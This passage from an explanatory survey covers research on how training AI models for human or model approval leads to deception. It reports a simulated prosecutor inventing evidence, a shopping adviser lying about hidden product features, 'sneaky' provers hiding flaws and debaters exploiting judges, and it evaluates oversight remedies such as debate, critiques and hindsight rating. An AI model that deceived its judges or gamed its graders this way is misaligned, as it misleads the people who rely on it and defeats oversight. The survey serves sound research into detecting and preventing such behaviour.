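With a juror that started at 10 per cent, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86, out of a possible 90, after 100 training steps. Over the same training, its claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. One case was the trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in January 1804, when rumours of a ghost had alarmed Hammersmith for weeks. The evidence described the rumours and a warning to Millwood about his white clothes, but it did not include the prosecutor's claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

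Across 8,800 trials, misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and making plain logical arguments were all associated with larger shifts in probability. The reward did not depend on which tactic was used, so training could favour whichever one the model found first.

The prosecutor models did not always seem to recognise their own inventions. Wei and colleagues showed them claims that they or their earlier versions had invented, and asked whether each was true. As training went on, the models accepted more of the same inventions as fact, and they did worse when asked in the middle of a trial. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting inventions, but they used about as many improper tactics as before. Deducting points for each improper tactic cut the number by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved much less.

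The main limitation is that the juror was a language model, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently. The same model also counted the false claims, so a mistake in its reading could affect both the reward and the measurement. The juror also could not see the list of evidence, which would have exposed any invented fact about a document. Such an invention is therefore more like the robot's hand in front of the camera than a bad argument in plain view.

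### Tests on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each talked with a model about a political issue and stated their opinion before and after. In some conversations, the program generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, used a reward model to predict how far each would shift the person's opinion, and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The reward model had been fitted to 56,283 earlier conversations.

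With openly available models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Accuracy also fell in the simulated trials, but by far more. One likely reason for the difference is that the program only chose among replies the model would have written anyway, whereas training can make new kinds of reply common. Training a model to copy persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion.

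False claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a shift in opinion of about 0.3 points, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims grew. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, having more false ones made no further difference. The falsehoods look like a by-product of saying more. A rater would still be rewarding the quantity of evidence and getting worse evidence as a result.

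Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found no such benefit from optimising on preferences. They had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions. After a small model was trained on persuasive arguments, its texts changed readers' opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than before. Then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. In the British study, by contrast, the reward model helped and copying did nothing.

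The null result is weak evidence against the danger. The arguments came from an existing collection, so the model never received a score for its own attempts, and the researchers chose their training settings by whether the output was coherent, not whether it persuaded anyone. Both studies also measured opinions on questions with no right answer, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, so neither study can give a false positive rate.

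*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) used problems with right answers and deliberately trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a checking model would accept. Over successive rounds, the flaws were confined to smaller parts of the solution, and people working under time pressure found them harder to spot. This supports the step that Wen and colleagues needed, from exploiting an automatic judge to misleading a human one. But the sneaky model was rewarded for being wrong, so the experiment cannot show that training for approval would have the same result.

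None of these studies repeats the reading experiment with the full story and human judges. The closest is a shopping task in *RLHS*, where a small model learned to advise customers from the immediate ratings of a language model playing the customer. During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses got the top rating, but responses in a shopping test also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

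In *RLHS*, 200 people then took the customer's place. Half used this adviser, and half used one whose simulated customers had learned how a purchase turned out before rating it. Each person needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the adviser because the features were hidden. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it lacked the feature, and up to 1 if it was the cheapest product that had it. Buying nothing scored 0.

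| Adviser trained on | Rating at once (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Value of the choice | Share who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is partly a case of hiding, because the features were hidden and a customer with the specifications could have caught a false claim. On average, the first group would have done better buying nothing than following the advice. Yet when an ordinary feedback form would have appeared, the two advisers' ratings were almost the same, with the worse adviser's slightly higher.

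## Giving judges a better view, more time and help

The shoppers in *RLHS* rated the worse adviser as highly as the better one until they learned what they had bought. OpenAI added white lines to the picture to deal with a blind spot, and style control adjusts votes after people have cast them. Other remedies change how people judge, by making them give reasons, giving them more time or help, or having them wait for the outcome. Some of these remedies work, but others have made judges slower or more confident without making them more accurate.

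### Reasons and criteria

People who have to explain a choice need a better reason than that one answer looked fuller. In *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank 15 language models and ask judges for such explanations. Each model plays a character in a social situation, such as a man whose new company is thriving while his friend's department faces cuts. It writes what the character thinks the others feel, want and know, and then what the character says or does. At least three trained people compare each pair of replies, and the majority decides. They judge up to nine aspects separately, from the reading of emotions to the final behaviour, and comment on the strengths and weaknesses of both replies. They must cite details from the replies and may not use vague praise such as "clearer". Experts check a sample of each person's work, and the researchers discard the batch if less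 than 75 per cent of the sample passes.

The winning reply was the longer one in 51.05 per cent of comparisons, close to what chance would give. Longer answers did much better in RSI Arena, but the replies in Social Arena are short and have little formatting, so length had less opportunity to matter. Wang and colleagues also had no comparison group that judged the same replies without criteria or comments, so they cannot tell how much the written reasons contributed. The order of the replies, which should not matter, may still have influenced people, since they chose the second reply 43.6 per cent of the time and the first 39.2 per cent.

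Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, directly compared judging with and without criteria. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers, alternating between two methods from task to task. In one, they scored each answer against criteria that legal experts had written for the task. In the other, they picked the better of two answers.

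Simple comparison favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for scoring against criteria (counting ties as half). It was also faster, at a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison against 4.7 minutes to score one answer. Answers of different quality received the same points on an individual criterion about three-quarters of the time.

But the better answers were also longer, so a lawyer who simply preferred longer answers would have done well. To check this, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which of the two was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for all the comparisons, removing it cuts the advantage from 17 points to about 6. That gives a success rate of about 56 per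 cent, hardly better than with the criteria. The effect of length need not be a bias, since a thorough legal answer may have to be long. Length may also have helped the scores from the criteria.

So using the criteria took the lawyers more time without making them better at recognising quality, though better lists of criteria might have helped more. A list also records why an answer got its score, so someone can later see which criterion a model has learned to satisfy without doing the rest of the job.

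### More time

It is harder to tell whether people judge better when they take longer, because those who take longer usually differ in other ways too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. In the first wave, 475 people working without help checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1 per cent of the time. In a later wave from the same pool of raters, those working without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time, and the average pace across all groups had fallen to 13 sentences an hour. But the raters had practised in the meantime, and some of the later groups also had an AI's findings to read, so the slower pace may not explain the improvement.

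Even plenty of time may not help a judge who already has an answer in mind. In the second study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

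After doing research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Those who had no further help got 74 per cent of the questions right, but would have got 75 per cent by accepting every answer without research. Recchia and colleagues suggest that when people found support for any claim in the answer, they took it as support for the conclusion. A second wave of freelancers earned an extra $15 for nearly every right answer, but they still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

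A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. They averaged 73 per cent, but two scored 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 freelancers in the main study, and two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to show that judges should form their own view first. The study also cannot show how much time mattered, because everyone had the same 20-minute target.

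### Critiques and evidence

A developer can have a model point out mistakes to judges. Checking a line of code that a critique has flagged is easier than searching the whole program. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also invented problems, which could lead a trusting judge to reject a good answer. Jain and colleagues add that the 2024 critic did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

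Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's help are useful. Their AI fact-checker searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences overall, but only 60.5 per cent of the 280 on which it was least confident. People without help were right about 69.3 per cent of those 280. Nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output.

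Showing people the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3 per cent. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, it did not reduce accuracy, which was 64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent without help.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them it could be wrong. Quotations were safer, probably because people still had to reach a verdict themselves.

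Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than raters without help. Help that suits beginners may therefore need to change or be removed as they improve.

Help with research can fail too. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the model whose answer they were checking. They did no better than the others (73 per cent against 74). Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

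The fact-checking study got its best results by dividing the work between the AI and people. The AI's verdict was accepted when its confidence was above 62 per cent, and a majority of human raters, who could see the quotations, decided the rest. This combination was right about 91.3 per cent of all the sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone and 80.6 per cent for a majority of unassisted people. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which was broadly true of these sentences. A model trained to satisfy the fact-checker might learn to produce errors that the fact-checker confidently accepts, and the human raters would never see them.

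### Two models arguing before a judge

A single adviser can leave out whatever weakens its case. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone. The method depends on false claims being easier to refute than to defend.

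Khan and colleagues gave this idea strong support in 2024. Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Recchia and colleagues report the reverse effect when a single adviser argued unopposed. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

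Debate has been less reliable when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. Carro and colleagues tested it with human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three turns each, of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among judges who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

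This is encouraging, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started about ten points lower. It rose 16 points but finished only nine points ahead. After the debate, more than four in ten judges still chose the wrong one of two claims. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help.

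Some other comparisons with human judges found smaller benefits or none. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues showed some people a model's arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, although these people did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. In the fact-checking study, showing people two opposing cases did not improve their accuracy, but it did not mislead them either, whereas showing them one case with a verdict did.

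To save money, a developer might use a weaker model as the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this promising for claims about COVID-19. After a debate, models given the profiles and beliefs of particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. But results varied widely in Carro and colleagues' study. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. It lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which shows that debate can lead a judge to abandon a right answer.

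The debaters in this experiment had not been trained to win, and they did not know what their judges believed. Training could teach debaters which false beliefs judges tend to hold and how to appeal to those beliefs. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that did train models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less specification gaming than standard training on an AI's feedback.

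### Rating after the outcome

A debate can expose a false claim only if the opponent knows it is false or can show that it is doubtful. Another approach is to wait to judge until the facts are known. A customer who rates an adviser at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. *RLHS* instead collects the rating after the customer has seen an outcome.

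In simplified form, let U(s, a) be the value to the customer of making choice a when the facts about the product are s. A rating given at once reflects

value now = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability that the customer gives to those facts after talking to the adviser. A rating given in hindsight reflects

value later = Σ p(s) × U(s, a)

where p(s) comes from a source that the adviser's words do not affect. This can be the real outcome, or a simulation by a model that does not read the conversation.

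Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a television with 8K would be worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If an adviser falsely says that a set has 8K and the customer is 90 per cent sure this is true, the purchase seems worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Honest advice leads the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so ratings given immediately favour the lie. Ratings given in hindsight favour honesty, because the purchase turned out to be worth −1.

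The consequences in training were simulated by a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer, produced the outcome and gave the feedback. In the later test, 200 real people chose products from a made-up shop. They then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and could keep it or return it. Far fewer of them regretted their choice when the adviser had been trained on hindsight (figures above). But they never used the products, so the test could not measure consequences that take longer to appear.

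People who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating, so an adviser that talked them out of a good purchase could still get a good rating. Real outcomes often leave the same gap, because people seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Errors in the simulation are another weakness. *RLHS* argues that they matter less than errors in the customer's beliefs, since the adviser cannot make the simulator produce a false outcome by lying. This is a good argument about lies, but the adviser still influences which product the customer buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training will favour an adviser that recommends it.

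### Replacing the judge with a check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so nobody needs to judge whether it is convincing. The program can run code on tests, verify each step of a formal proof or compare an answer with a known solution. Length, flattery and a confident tone don't affect the result. But the check is a written objective, so an answer can satisfy it without doing what its author intended, which is the problem that human choice was supposed to avoid. Sims's creatures, for example, scored well on a correct measure of speed by falling over.

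In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two simple tests made its programs more convincing but hardly more correct, while rewarding it for passing every test did make them more correct. A check therefore helps to the extent that it covers what people want, which someone has to work out in advance.

The mock shop provides another illustration. If a purchase has the feature the customer needs, its score in *RLHS* is

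value = lowest price of a product with the feature / price paid

Each product has eight features, but this formula counts only the one the customer asked for. A television with 8K at the lowest price scores 1, even if it is worse than its rivals in every other respect. The researchers used the formula to measure results, not to train the adviser. An adviser trained directly on it would have no reason to mention the other seven features.

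A language model that grades answers is also automatic, but it is not a check in this sense, because a persuasive argument can sway its verdict. It may also be a poor substitute for a person. On 152 examples from Social Arena, four leading models matched the experts' verdict only 43 to 45 per cent of the time, while a single human annotator matched it 84 per cent of the time. Guessing among the four possible verdicts would score about 25 per cent.

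### Costs and tests under pressure

Asking judges for reasons can add a lot of time or very little, depending on how carefully they were already reading. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average to judge each item, then about five minutes more to explain their reasoning aloud. They gave their explanations after their verdicts, so explaining could not have improved the verdicts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers took 419 seconds. Comparing them and also marking the passages that people liked or disliked took only 455 seconds, probably because the comparison already required close reading.

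The extra time adds up over a whole training run. The 900 comparisons behind the simulated backflip took less than an hour, but would have taken 90 hours at six minutes each and 300 hours at 20 minutes each. A team with a fixed budget would have to collect far fewer judgments, so the reward model would have to extrapolate more of people's preferences. More careful judging can reduce errors in the judgments while increasing errors in that extrapolation.

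The table gives the costs reported in these experiments, or estimates based on their figures. They come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. The last column shows whether anyone has tested each remedy on outputs from models trained to do well under it.

| Remedy | Cost | Tested on outputs trained to pass it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria with written comments | About $7.50 per vote, including recruitment and training | No |
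| Online research by the judge | About 20 minutes and $17.50 per question | No |
| Quotations from an AI fact-checker | About 4 minutes per sentence | No |
| Debate | Reading up to 600 words per question | Yes, but mostly with AI judges |
| Rating after a simulated outcome | Computing time for the simulation | Yes, with 200 people in a mock shop |
| Automatic tests of programs | Writing the tests, then computing time | Yes, and two simple tests were too few |

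The last column matters because a remedy may catch the mistakes that models already make but miss those that training makes more common. In the programming experiment, testing the judges only on programs written before training would have made them seem much harder to fool than they were.

RSI Arena held a second round of voting after training on the first, and the other remedies could be tested the same way. For example, its organisers could repeat both rounds with judges who must give specific reasons for each choice. Length might remain unimportant in the second round, or the models might learn to include details that are easy to cite as reasons, whether or not they are true.
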